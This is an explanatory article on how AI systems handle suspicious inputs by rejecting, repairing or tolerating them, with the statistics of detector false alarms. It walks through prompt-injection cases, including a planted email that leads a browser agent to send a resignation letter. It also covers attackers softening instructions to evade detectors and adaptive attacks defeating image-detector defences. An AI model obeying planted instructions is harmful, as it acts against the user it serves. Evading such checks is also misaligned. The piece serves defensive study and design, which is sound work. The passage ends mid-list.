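# Reject, repair or tolerate: choosing how an AI system handles suspicious inputs

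## The three responses to a suspicious input

An AI system that takes in outside material, such as photographs, typed prompts, emails or web pages, may receive an input that someone has crafted to make it misbehave. The people who build and run the system can prepare for this in three ways. They can reject the input, which means refusing to process anything that a detector flags. They can repair it, which means altering it to remove the harmful part and then processing what remains. Engineers call this purification for images and sanitisation for text. Or they can tolerate it, which means letting it in but relying on several responses instead of one, or limiting what a response can do, so that one bad input does not decide the outcome. Each method has to work on inputs that are only suspicious, because nobody knows in advance which ones are attacks, and a harmless email can look much like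 a malicious one.

### One planted email

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains that the company's Atlas web browser has an agent that views pages, clicks and types on the user's behalf. OpenAI built an automated attacker to look for weaknesses, and The Decoder describes one of the exploits it found. The attacker plants an email in the user's inbox with hidden instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office message, the agent comes across the planted email, follows its instructions and sends the resignation letter instead.

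If the builders had chosen to reject, a detector would flag the email before the agent acted on it, and the agent would refuse to process it. The user would see a warning, and the task would either stop or continue without that email. OpenAI's fix looks much like this to the user. After a security update, the agent detected the planted instructions and flagged them to the user, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks*. A system that rejects the whole email also loses any information the user needed from it, such as the dates of a meeting.

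Repair would cut out the planted passage and pass the rest to the agent. The user would get the out-of-office message but, unless the system adds a notice, might never learn that anything happened. The Hacker News (2025) describes roughly this approach in a component of Google's Gemini assistant, where classifiers filter out the malicious instructions and Gemini still generates a safe response.

A system built to tolerate the email lets the agent read all of it. The agent may even write the resignation letter, but it cannot send mail until the user approves. The user sees a request to confirm a resignation they never asked for, and declines. Another version runs the agent several times on slightly altered copies of the inbox and uses the response that most runs agree on.

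Real products mix these responses. Google (2025) lists five defences added to Gemini on top of the model's own training: classifiers for planted instructions, reminders to the model to keep to the user's task (which Google calls "security thought reinforcement"), cleaning of formatting code and removal of suspicious links, requests for user confirmation, and user notifications about blocked attacks. The classifiers detect attacks, the cleaning repairs inputs, and the confirmation requests limit the model's actions. Someone judging such a product therefore mostly needs to know which layer provides most of the protection and what happens when it fails.

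### Who attacks, and who meets the refusal

The planted email is a prompt injection, in which a third party attacks a user by putting instructions into content that a model reads while working for that user. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) calls this indirect prompt injection and gives emails, documents and calendar invitations as typical carriers. In direct injection, by contrast, the attacker types the malicious commands into the prompt.

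A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give help it was trained to refuse. The user is the attacker, and the potential victims are the company running the model and anyone the help might hurt.

Adversarial examples are older and mostly concern images. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual definition. Given a classifier *f* and an image *x* of class *y*, the attacker adds a carefully chosen change δ, usually capped in size, so that *f*(*x* + δ) is a class other than *y*. If the cap is small enough, the two images look the same to a person. The attacker can be anyone able to alter the image before it reaches the classifier, including the person who submits it or someone who tampers with it on the way.

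These differences determine who is affected when the system refuses. In a chat, that is whoever typed the prompt, so a correct alarm stops only the attacker, while a false one turns away an honest user with a harmless question. With prompt injection, a refusal affects the user whether or not the alarm is correct. A correct alarm still interrupts the work of someone who did nothing wrong, and a false one withholds an innocent colleague's email from them. An attacker can also block the user's task by writing a message that trips the alarm, even if it never hijacks the agent. Images can resemble either case, depending on whether the person who submitted the picture is the one who tampered with it. Rejection therefore suits jailbreaks better than planted instructions, where there is more reason to want the task finished.

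### What the measures count

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that illustrates the standard measures. Its 839 participants wrote emails meant to make a simulated email assistant send a message that its user had not asked for. They made 461,640 submissions in two phases, against several defences and two language models of the period, Phi-3 and GPT-4o-mini.

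The detection rate is the share of attacks that a detector flags. Among first-phase emails that had triggered the assistant's send function, a text classifier like those in commercial products flagged 60%, while a second language model prompted to act as a judge flagged 99%.

The false alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs that a detector flags, and it depends heavily on which harmless inputs the testers use. The judge flagged none of the short synthetic emails that the organisers had written, but it flagged 5% of 1,000 real workplace emails from the Enron archive, which are longer and messier and include forwarded threads and ordinary requests. Flagging an email whenever any detector fired raised the rate to 10%, which Abdelnabi and colleagues consider too high for deployment without more calibration. Even at 5%, most alarms can be false if attacks are rare.

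The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that achieve the attacker's goal, so it depends on what counts as an attempt and what counts as the goal. To succeed in the contest, an email had to reach the assistant, evade the defence, and trigger the send function with the right recipient and content. About 3,000 of the 371,000 first-phase submissions did so, or under 1%. The rates were much higher when counted by team. In the setting where the planted email also had to make GPT-4o-mini leak a profit forecast from another email, 60% of the teams that tried to get past the text classifier eventually succeeded, as did 17% of those that tried to get past all the defences combined. Readers should check whether a success rate is per attempt or per attacker, because the per-attacker rate matters more when an attacker can keep trying without penalty.

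The same counts show why a detection rate and a success rate have to be read together. About 19% of the emails that the detectors caught had made the assistant call the send function, compared with 4% of those they missed. Blunter instructions were apparently both more effective and easier to detect, so attackers who toned them down to evade the detector also made them less likely to work.

Utility is how well the system does its ordinary work with the defence in place. An evaluation that leaves it out can make a broken system look secure. One defence in the contest, spotlighting, wraps incoming emails in markers, replaces the spaces between words with a random string, and tells the model not to follow instructions in text marked this way. When Phi-3 had many emails to read, almost no attack on it succeeded under spotlighting. Abdelnabi and colleagues suspect that the model could not process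 the odd formatting, which would also have kept it from following the attackers' instructions.

All of these numbers depend on how the testers attacked. A static test uses a fixed list of known attacks. In an adaptive test, the attacker knows the defence and designs the input to defeat it, usually over many tries. On earlier benchmarks, which rely on a small number of templates, fewer than 5% of attacks succeeded against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection. When the contest's emails were replayed against it, 32% succeeded. That replay was also a static test, because people had written the emails to beat other models. The 32% is therefore more informative than the 5%, but an adaptive attack might succeed more often.

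### Where one response turns into another

Carlini and colleagues sort most defences against adversarial examples into three groups, which don't quite match the three responses. One is detectors, which reject inputs, and another is purification, which repairs them. The third trains the classifier itself to get altered images right. This training changes the model, whereas rejecting, repairing and tolerating are ways to handle an input when it arrives, so a builder can combine the training with any of them. OpenAI similarly trained the updated Atlas agent directly against attacks like the resignation email, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas*.

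Response-consistency checks are harder to classify. The system runs on several altered copies of the input and compares the responses. Suppose an email agent does this with five copies, and four runs draft an out-of-office message while one writes a resignation. If the system follows the majority, the user gets the out-of-office message and the planted instruction has no effect, which is tolerance. If it stops whenever the runs disagree, the user gets a warning and no message, which is rejection with extra computation. Carlini and colleagues therefore class feature squeezing, a 2017 defence that compares a classifier's outputs on an image and on simplified copies of it, as a detector.

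The final step also affects which errors matter. Harmless input sometimes produces one stray response in five, which has no effect under the majority rule but triggers a false alarm under the alarm rule. If an attack captures three of the five runs, the system carries it out under the majority rule but still detects it under the alarm rule. If the attack captures all five, both rules fail.

Repair has a similar ambiguity, which turns on whether it runs on everything or only on what a detector has flagged. Google DeepMind (2025) tested paraphrasing among other defences for Gemini, meaning that a model rewords the incoming text in the hope that a planted instruction loses its grip. Applied to every input, paraphrasing needs no detector and cannot raise a false alarm, but every user pays in delay and lost detail. Applied only to flagged inputs it is cheaper, and it inherits the detector's mistakes.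 Let *d* be the detection rate, *r* the share of flagged attacks that still succeed after repair, and *s* the share of missed attacks that succeed. The overall attack success rate is then

*d* × *r* + (1 − *d*) × *s*.

Even a perfect repair, with *r* = 0, leaves (1 − *d*) × *s*, because attacks the detector misses are never repaired. If such a repair had relied on the contest's text classifier, about 40% of the emails able to trigger the send function would have reached the assistant unchanged. When a false alarm occurs, repair deletes a sentence from a genuine email, while rejection withholds the whole email. Losing a sentence is a smaller loss, but the user is less likely to notice it.

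### Older roots

Rejection as a formal option comes from work on machines that read printed characters. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (1957), Chow treated worn type and noisy equipment as a problem in statistical decision theory and looked for the system that makes the fewest errors for a given rejection rate. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) described the best rejection rule and how errors and rejections trade off under it.

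Suppose a system chooses between two classes, with a loss of 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer and *c* for a rejection, where *c* is below one half. If the more probable class has probability *p*, answering has an expected loss of 1 − *p*. The system should therefore answer when 1 − *p* is less than *c*, that is, when *p* is above 1 − *c*, and otherwise reject. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of *c* = 0.2, where the system answers only if *p* is above 0.8. The decision is the same whether *p* is 0.88 or 0.96.

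Chow's rule doesn't account for an attacker. It needs the true probability, but in practice the system substitutes the classifier's own confidence, which an attacker can raise while causing a wrong answer. Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Under attack, an ordinary classifier got 0.22% of the images right. They then had it answer "don't know" whenever its confidence fell below a threshold, set to reject at most 5% of its correct answers. It got 0.18% of the remaining images right. For a classifier trained on adversarial examples, adding this option raised accuracy from 54% to 57%.

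Pang and colleagues also argue that a rejector should turn away inputs that the model will get wrong, whether or not someone has tampered with them, because classifiers with that special training label more than half of adversarial images correctly. The designer of an email filter similarly has to decide whether to reject planted instructions that the assistant would have ignored anyway.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey, separates two reasons for declining to answer. In ambiguity rejection, the model cannot reliably tell the classes apart for inputs like the one it received. In novelty rejection, the input is too unlike the training data, and the survey puts adversarial examples here. A planted instruction fits neither category very well. Office email is full of instructions, so a message asking someone to send a confirmation doesn't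 look unusual. The survey's distinction between separated and dependent rejectors applies better. A separated rejector filters inputs before they reach the model, so a builder can add it to any existing model and avoid running that model on rejected inputs. A dependent rejector uses the model's output, so it can pick up signs that the model is going wrong. A text classifier in front of an email assistant is a separated rejector, and a consistency check that ends in an alarm is a dependent one.

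Computer security developed detection separately. The textbook chapter *A Historical Perspective* begins its timeline in 1980, when James P. Anderson wrote in a technical report that audit records could reveal misuse of a computer. Six years later, Denning's *An Intrusion-Detection Model* presented the model usually regarded as the field's founding work. It rests on the hypothesis that break-ins show up in audit records as abnormal patterns of use.

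Other researchers in the same years assumed that some intruders would get in. *Intrusion Tolerance and the MAFTIA project* (Deswarte and Powell) traces this work back to an intrusion-tolerant file system of 1985. *Intrusion Tolerance in Distributed Computing Systems* (Deswarte, Blain and Fabre) defines a system as intrusion-tolerant if an intrusion into part of it does not endanger the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its data and services. *An Intrusion-Tolerant Security Server for an Open Distributed System* (Blain and Deswarte, 1990) describes a design that achieves this by spreading the security functions over several sites. No single site needs to be trustworthy, because an intruder gains nothing by breaking into a minority of them.

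That design relies on isolation, because an intruder at one site has physical access only to that site. Five runs of one language model on five altered copies of an email are much less isolated, since they share any weakness in the model. The vote helps only to the extent that the alterations disrupt the attack in most of the runs. A confirmation step is isolated because the code that holds back the outgoing message is outside the model, where the planted text cannot rewrite it. The planted text could still make the resignation letter look like something the user wanted to send.

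## Working out how many alarms will be false

A detector that almost never flags harmless input can still be wrong about nearly every input it flags if attacks are rarer than its false alarms. Calculating how often its alarms are false requires two more measures, the base rate (the share of all inputs that are attacks) and precision (the share of flagged inputs that are attacks).

Let *b* be the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate. Out of *N* inputs, *b* × *N* are attacks, and the detector flags a share *d* of them. The remaining (1 − *b*) × *N* are harmless, and it flags a share *f* of those. So

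precision = *b* × *d* / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*).

This is Bayes' rule, which turns the chance of an alarm given an attack into the chance of an attack given an alarm. It is often easier to use as a ratio:

true alarms per false alarm = *b* / (1 − *b*) × *d* / *f*.

The traffic determines *b* / (1 − *b*), the odds that an input is an attack before the detector checks it. The detector determines *d* / *f*, the ratio of its detection rate to its false-alarm rate. When a detector with *d* / *f* = 100 flags an input, the odds that the input is an attack rise by a factor of 100, for example from one in a million to one in 10,000.

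### The argument from intrusion detection

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applies this rule to software that watches computers for break-ins. The paper starts with a disease that affects one person in 10,000 and a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. In a population of a million, 99 of the 100 sick people and about 10,000 healthy people test positive, so someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

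Axelsson then imagined a small office network that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records, so *b* is 2 in 100,000. Suppose the detector catches every intrusion and has a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000. A third of its alarms are still false. Lowering the detection rate to 70% reduces precision only from 67% to 58%, but raising the false alarm rate tenfold instead reduces it to 17%. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for such a system.

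People also stop responding to alarms that are usually false. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) cites studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships, which suggest that most operators stop trusting an alarm by the time half of its warnings are false. An AI system that rejects inputs automatically has no operator, but users who keep seeing warnings about harmless pages may learn to click through them.

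The office network was hypothetical, and the 1999 paper describes its probabilities as subjective and calls for measurements. Such a measurement now exists for instructions planted in web pages.

### How rare planted instructions are on the web

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Their sample covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts. They looked for 3,963 stock phrases, most of them ways of telling a model to disregard its instructions, and checked the matches by hand, labelling similar ones in groups. They confirmed planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about 8 in a million.

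A detector with a false alarm rate of 0.1%, run on the same pages, would flag about 1.2 million harmless ones. Even if it caught all 9,676 real cases, only 0.8% of its alarms would be genuine. For half of the alarms to be genuine, the false alarm rate would have to be about 8 in a million, roughly 120 times lower.

The search itself shows how low the false alarm rate must be for most alarms to be real. The stock phrases matched 20,350 pages, of which 10,674 were harmless tutorials, documentation, code examples and news stories about prompt injection. More than half of the flagged pages were therefore false alarms, even though the false alarm rate was only about 9 in a million, far below anything reported for the trained detectors discussed here. The rate was this low because the phrase list was narrow, and nobody knows how many attacks it missed.

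Google ran into the same problem in a scan of Common Crawl for planted instructions, published in 2026. A simple search mostly found research papers, educational posts and security articles. Google then used its Gemini model to check whether the suspicious text in each match fit the page's subject or looked out of place, and people reviewed what remained.

False alarms also add up over a task. Suppose an agent reads 50 harmless pages to answer one question, and its errors are independent. With a false alarm rate of 0.1% per page, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 5%. At 0.5% per page, it is about 22%. If every alarm stops the task, those are the percentages of such tasks that users will see stopped by mistake.

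### Why another system's rate will differ

Khodayari and colleagues describe their count as a lower bound. The phrase list misses instructions that are indirect, disguised, worded in a new way or not in English, and the search did not look inside images. Common Crawl rarely reaches pages behind a login. A site can also show the planted text only to particular AI agents and serve a clean page to everyone else, including Common Crawl's crawler. Two search services that index internet-connected servers found another 2,046 affected pages.

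Correcting for this could raise the base rate a good deal, but it would have to rise more than a hundredfold before most alarms from the detector with the 0.1% rate were genuine. Growth alone is unlikely to raise it that much soon. Google found that the malicious category in its scans grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. If all planted instructions grew by that much, precision in the example would rise from 0.8% to just over 1%.

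Some corrections lower the base rate instead, because many of the planted instructions the researchers confirmed would not count as attacks for every system. They found 15,387 across all their sources. About 4,100 tried to stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material, and 3,100 tried to expose bots, for example by asking any AI that filled in a form to include a particular word. Some instructions could have more than one aim. Only 13 tried to extract secrets or system prompts, so someone who mainly fears data theft faces a base rate on the open web much lower than 8 in a million.

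The rate also varies with the sites an agent visits. It was lower on the 10,000 most popular domains and rose sharply beyond the top 100,000. Job listings and shopping sites had higher rates even among fairly popular domains. The 9,676 pages were on only 285 hosts, so many agents will never encounter one, while an agent that works on an affected site may see hundreds.

An alarm is much more likely to be genuine when the recipient is a targeted victim. Suppose an attacker sends one planted email to an executive who receives 200 emails that week, and the company's detector catches 90% of attacks and flags 0.1% of harmless emails. On average it will flag 0.9 attacks and 0.2 harmless emails, so about 82% of the alarms in that inbox will be genuine, whereas almost all of the same detector's alarms on the open web were false. A provider that pools the mail of millions of users knows only the average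 attack rate, which may justify a threshold that is right for most people but too high to protect the executive well. Where a provider can tell who is more exposed, such as staff who approve payments, it makes sense to set their threshold separately.

### What happens to a good detector

*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested prompt injection detectors on 40,479 distinct prompts. Shire and Kim trained three detectors, a simple one based on word counts and two built on the small language models DistilBERT and DeBERTa. They also tested two ready-made injection detectors and two general safety classifiers. The attacks came from a fixed collection, so this was a static test.

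The DeBERTa detector had an F1 score of 0.988 on the ordinary test set, where 53% of the prompts were attacks. F1 combines precision and detection rate, and its maximum is 1. Shire and Kim then calculated the precision the same detector would have if attacks were rarer. The last row of the table extends their figures to the rate that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web.

| Harmless share of inputs | Precision, DeBERTa detector | Precision, DistilBERT detector |
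|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.893 | 0.813 |
| 99% | 0.431 | 0.284 |
| 99.9% | 0.070 | 0.038 |
| 99.9992% (web rate, calculated) | 0.0006 | 0.0003 |

The detector is equally good in every row, and only the traffic changes. Each of the published DeBERTa figures implies the same *d* / *f* of about 75. At the web rate, one DeBERTa alarm in about 1,650 would be genuine. A buyer who knows *d* / *f* can work out the precision for any base rate, but can learn little about traffic where attacks are rare from an F1 score measured on a test set that is half attacks.

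### Harmless text that looks like an attack

The value of *f* depends on what people write about, though the calculation treats it as fixed. Shire and Kim assembled 1,472 harmless prompts that discuss security, system prompts or the behaviour of AI models without trying to override anything. They took 872 from public collections of conversations and instructions, and wrote the other 600 to be difficult. A second person relabelled 200 without seeing the first labels, and for 199 of them the two labels agreed on whether the prompt was harmless.

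The DeBERTa detector flagged 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts, but 31% of the security-related prompts from public collections and 48% of the specially written ones. One prompt asked for help making a legal research tool resist hijacking. The word-count detector gave it an 85% probability of being an attack.

Raising the threshold, the score above which a detector flags a prompt, may not reduce false alarms enough while keeping F1 high. Shire and Kim tried the whole range of thresholds for the three detectors they had trained, over five training runs each. No threshold in any run met both their targets of an F1 of at least 0.95 and no more than 10% of the security-related prompts from public collections flagged. Among thresholds that met the F1 target, the lowest average share of these prompts flagged was 23% for DeBERTa, 24% for the word-count detector and 28% for DistilBERT.

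In one DeBERTa run, the detector gave 63% of the harmless security-related prompts a score of 0.1 or less, but wrongly gave 32% a score of 0.9 or more, with few in between. A threshold high enough to let that 32% through also lets through too many attacks. Recalibrating the scores to be less overconfident doesn't help either, because the prompts stay in the same order.

Retraining helped only on prompts like those in the training data. After Shire and Kim added 419 harmless security-related examples of their own to that data, the DeBERTa detector flagged 0.1% of the specially written prompts instead of 48%. On prompts from public collections, the rate fell only from 31.4% to 31.0%. A vendor's test results are therefore weak evidence that it has fixed such false alarms if the vendor also wrote the test prompts.

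These rates come from prompts chosen to cause trouble, and Shire and Kim warn against reading them as forecasts. What matters is how common such prompts are. If a share *h* of harmless traffic is security-related, the overall rate for the DeBERTa detector is roughly

*f* = (1 − *h*) × 1.2% + *h* × 31%.

At *h* = 4%, the overall false-alarm rate is about twice the ordinary one, and half of the false alarms affect people discussing security. For a company that sells security software, *h* could be far higher.

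Single words can trigger some false alarms. *InjecGuard* (2024) introduced NotInject, a set of harmless prompts that contain words common in attacks, such as "ignore". Two widely used detectors, from ProtectAI and Meta, labelled a harmless sentence containing that word as malicious. *InjecGuard* calls this over-defence and argues that the detectors have learned to rely on trigger words as a shortcut.

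Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, ran NotInject on eight guard models, most of them trained to recognise harmful content in general. They split the results by the number of trigger words, with 113 prompts at each level. IBM's Granite Guardian flagged 1.8% of prompts with one trigger word, 5.3% with two and 10.6% with three. Qwen3Guard's rate rose from zero to 3.5%. ShieldGemma flagged nothing, and neither did LLaDA-Guard, which Lek and colleagues built.

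A result with no false alarms is weaker evidence than it seems, partly because a model that rarely flags anything will also pass. The two general safety classifiers that Shire and Kim tested flagged fewer of the security-related prompts than the detectors the pair had trained, but caught under half of the attacks. The sample is also small. When a test of *n* harmless inputs produces no false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3 / *n*, with 95% confidence. For 339 prompts that is 0.9%, and a rate that high would make more than 99.9% of alarms false at the web's base rate.

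### When blocking pays

Whether to block depends on more than the detector's precision. Smoke detectors mostly respond to burnt toast, but people keep them because a fire is so much worse than a false alarm. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that in computer networks, acting on every signal is expensive when few users are hackers, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless.

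Let *L* be the cost of a breach and *W* the cost of wrongly blocking a harmless input. Assume for now that every attack that gets through causes a breach. Compared with letting everything in, blocking saves *b* × *d* × *L* per input on average and costs (1 − *b*) × *f* × *W*. It pays when

*L* / *W* > (1 − *b*) × *f* / (*b* × *d*).

The right-hand side is the number of false alarms per true alarm. If a million inputs include 10 attacks, a system with a false alarm rate of 0.5% and a detection rate of 90% blocks 9 attacks and about 5,000 harmless inputs. Blocking is therefore worthwhile only if a breach does more than about 556 times as much harm as a wrongful block. If a wrongful block wastes two minutes of someone's time, a breach has to be as bad as wasting about 18 hours.

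That test may be easy to meet for an agent that can move money. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint found a page with a complete PayPal transaction written out for agents able to make payments. For an assistant that can only summarise pages, the worst outcome is often a bad summary, and 556 wrongful blocks may well be worse.

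If only a share *s* of the attacks that get through succeed, the break-even ratio rises to 556 / *s*. Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of the planted instructions they had found. Small models that received the page as plain text followed the instruction in 8% of trials, the highest rate for any group. At that rate, a breach would have to do about 7,000 times as much harm as a wrongful block. Most of those instructions were crude and fixed, so a skilled attacker could probably do better.

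The ratio measures a detector's overall performance and can mislead someone who is choosing a threshold. The DeBERTa detector that Shire and Kim trained caught 98.4% of attacks at a false alarm rate of 1%, and over 99% at 5%. With 10 attacks in a million inputs, moving from 1% to 5% would block about 40,000 more harmless inputs and catch at most 0.16 more attacks, which is at least 250,000 extra false alarms for each extra attack caught. The average at the 5% setting, around 5,000 false alarms per attack caught, does not show this. Whoever sets the threshold should therefore compare *L* / *W* with the number of extra false alarms per extra attack caught.

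The calculation compares blocking only with doing nothing. A system that instead asks the user to confirm, or removes one sentence and continues, has a smaller *W* and can tolerate many more false alarms.

### Estimating the numbers for one's own traffic

The false alarm rate is the easiest of the three to measure. The operator runs the detector on real traffic for a few weeks, recording what it flags but blocking nothing. As long as attacks are much rarer than flags, nearly all the flags are false and the share of traffic flagged is close to *f*. Published rates are a poor substitute. Shire and Kim's DistilBERT detector flagged 0.2% of harmless medical texts and 25% of harmless legal ones, and the legal figure varied widely between training runs.

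The detection rate has to come from staged attacks, and it will be too high if real attackers adapt. But calculating the break-even ratio doesn't require it. The ratio is the number of false alarms divided by the number of true alarms, and people can count both by checking the flagged inputs. Missed attacks don't affect the choice between blocking and doing nothing, because blocking would not have stopped them. They do affect how much danger remains, but a random check of unflagged inputs is unlikely to find them. If one input in a million is a missed attack, reviewing 10,000 unflagged inputs has a 1% chance of finding one.

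Checking the flags takes a lot of work. In the example above, reviewers would have to read about 5,009 flagged inputs to find nine attacks, and a random sample of 500 would contain about one. Grouping near-identical flags, as Khodayari and colleagues did, or screening them first with a language model, as in Google's scan, saves much of this work. However, any attack the model labels a false alarm is left out of the count.

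When attacks are rare, even a perfect review gives only a rough estimate of how many to expect. If reviewers confirm nine attacks in a million inputs, the usual 95% interval for the expected number runs from about 4 to 17. With 5,000 false alarms, the break-even ratio could be anywhere from about 290 to 1,200. If reviewers confirm no attacks, the expected number could be as high as 3, so the ratio is probably above 1,700, with no upper limit.

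Even these intervals are too narrow if attacks come in groups, since they assume that each attack arrives independently. Nine planted emails from one sender are closer to one event than to nine, and next month may bring none or fifty. The web figures have the same weakness, because the number of independent decisions to plant something is probably closer to the 285 hosts than to the 9,676 pages.

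An operator can still use a range to decide whether to block. Suppose the review found nine attacks, which puts the estimate between 290 and 1,200 false alarms per attack. Across that whole range, blocking loses money if the operator expects an attack that gets through to cost, on average, 50 times as much as a wrongful block, and saves money if the operator expects it to cost 10,000 times as much. If the expected figure is 600 times, reviewing the flags from a million inputs isn't enough to tell whether blocking saves money. Narrowing the estimate to within about 20% would take around 100 confirmed attacks, which at this rate means reviewing the flags from 11 million inputs.

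## Rejecting manipulated images

An image detector computes a score for each image, such as how uncertain the classifier is about it, and compares the score with a threshold to decide whether to reject the image. In Pang and colleagues' version of the rule, *M*(*x*) measures how certain the system is about image *x*, and *t* is the threshold. The system gives the classifier's answer if *M*(*x*) ≥ *t* and answers "don't know" otherwise.

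The simplest score is the classifier's confidence, the highest probability it gives any class. Other detectors measure how far the network's internal activity on a picture lies from its usual activity on pictures of that class, or use a second network to check the first. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) left the classifier unchanged and trained a copy of it as a verifier, using images designed to fool both. If the classifier answers "truck" and the verifier gives trucks a probability of 3%, the picture gets a suspicion score of 0.97.

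Setting the threshold requires only clean images. Vashagh and Razavi-Far held out 15% of their training images, scored them, and set the threshold for each class at the 95th percentile of its scores. About 5% of clean images should then trigger false alarms, and 5.6% of new CIFAR-10 photographs did. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) describes a detector for models that take both images and text, with a target false alarm rate of 2%. If one image in 10,000 is an attack, that rate means about 200 false alarms per attack.

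### Manipulated images and misclassified ones

Pang and colleagues want to reject images that a classifier will get wrong, manipulated or not. They start from true confidence, their term for the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct class. Suppose the classifier answers "cat" with confidence 0.7. If the image shows a cat, the true confidence is also 0.7, but if it shows a dog, the true confidence is at most 0.3, because the probabilities add up to 1. So when the classifier's confidence is above one half, the true confidence is above one half if the answer is right and below one half if it is wrong.

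Such a score would be useful. In their test of a classifier trained on adversarial examples, rejecting by ordinary confidence raised accuracy under attack from 54% to only 57%. Rejecting by true confidence would have raised it to 89%, with the same loss of correct answers.

But computing the true confidence requires knowing the right answer. Pang and colleagues therefore estimate it by training a small extra network that outputs a number *A*(*x*) between 0 and 1. The system multiplies the confidence by *A*(*x*) to get a "rectified" confidence. Ideally *A*(*x*) equals the true confidence divided by the confidence, which is 1 when the classifier is right. Pang and colleagues prove that if *A*(*x*) is within ξ/2 of this ideal value and the confidence is above 1/(2 − ξ), the rectified confidence is above one half for right answers and below one half for wrong ones. With ξ = 0.1, *A*(*x*) can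 be off by 0.05 and the confidence has to exceed about 0.53.

The two coupled metrics, ordinary confidence and rectified confidence, are guaranteed to tell right answers from wrong ones only where the extra network is accurate, and an attacker can look for images where it isn't. In one test, only about half of the attacked images met the conditions for this guarantee. The practical gain was also small. Under a stronger attack on the classifier alone, accuracy on the images it still answered rose from 57.3% with ordinary confidence to 58.2% with rectified confidence. Fooling both the classifier and the rejector required changes about 2.6 times as large as fooling the classifier alone, but an existing energy-based rejector did almost as well on that measure.

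### Ten detectors under attack

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detection methods from seven recent papers. They used CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They considered three attackers. The first doesn't know the detector exists. The second knows everything about it, including its parameters. The third knows the method and how the defender trained it, but has no access to the trained detector.

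The attack searches for the smallest change that makes the classifier choose a particular wrong class. When the attacker knows about the detector, the changed image must also pass as clean. The table gives the results for the first two attackers. "Larger" refers to the average change, relative to that needed to fool an undefended classifier. Principal components are the directions in which a set of images varies most.

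| What the detector used | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker who knows it fully |
|---|---|---|
| An extra "adversarial" class in the classifier | Caught 98.5% (digits) | Every attack succeeded, changes 10% larger |
| A second network reading the image | Caught 98% (digits) | Every attack succeeded, changes 13% larger |
| A second network reading the classifier's inner layers | Caught 81%, with 28% false alarms (photographs) | Attacks succeeded, changes 34% larger |
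| Principal components of the image | Worked on digits, not on photographs | Attacks succeeded |
| A classifier limited to the leading principal components | No separate test | Easier to fool than an ordinary image network |
| Principal components of the inner layers | First stage caught 62%, with 37% false alarms (digits) | Not needed |
| A statistical comparison of two sets of images | Found no difference, even with 10,000 photographs | Not needed |
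| Similarity to training images in the last hidden layer | Worked on digits, not on photographs | Attacks succeeded on digits, changes 86% larger |
| Agreement between runs with random parts of the network switched off | Caught 75% (digits) and 95% (photographs) | 98% succeeded, changes 80% larger (digits) or five times as large (photographs) |
| Blurring the image first | Undid 80% of the weaker attacks | Attacks succeeded, changes no larger |

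Whichever detector was attacked, the altered photographs still looked like the originals. Keeping the detector secret did not help much. Carlini and Wagner trained two copies of the extra-class detector on separate halves of the digit data, attacked one copy and tried the resulting images on the other. The images fooled the second copy 98% of the time, with changes only 4% larger than the same procedure needed against undefended classifiers.

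Several of the original papers had reported much better results because they used weak attacks. The detector that read the inner layers, for example, caught 99% of images made with two simple attacks. The detector based on principal components was instead picking up faint marks that the attacks of the time left in the black borders of MNIST digits. It stopped working on photographs, which have no such border.

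The detector with randomly switched-off parts was the hardest to beat, and the only one Carlini and Wagner say they did not completely break. Their first attack designed for it failed because the detector still caught 60% of the images. They found that the detector's score was guiding their search poorly, changed the search's objective, and then succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attempt, the detector would have looked fairly secure. How much a failed adaptive attack reveals about a defence therefore depends on how hard the attackers tried, and a defence's own inventors have little reason to keep trying.

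Carlini and Wagner also recommend reporting the detection rate at a 1% false alarm rate instead of overall accuracy. A detector with 60% accuracy might catch many attacks with no false alarms, or it might flag a large share of clean images.

### Turning a detector into a classifier

Breaking ten detectors doesn't show that a better one is impossible. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) gives a more general reason for doubt. It proves that a robust detector can be turned into a robust classifier, though a very slow one.

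In the proof, a detector is a classifier together with its "don't know" option. A detector is robust on a clean image *x* at distance *e* if it labels *x* correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every image within *e* of *x*. A classifier that cannot reject images is robust at that distance only if it labels all of them correctly.

Suppose someone has a detector that is robust at distance *e* on 90% of images. The classifier receives an image *z*, which may be an altered version of *x*, and works as follows:

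1. Run the detector on *z*. If it gives a label, return that label.
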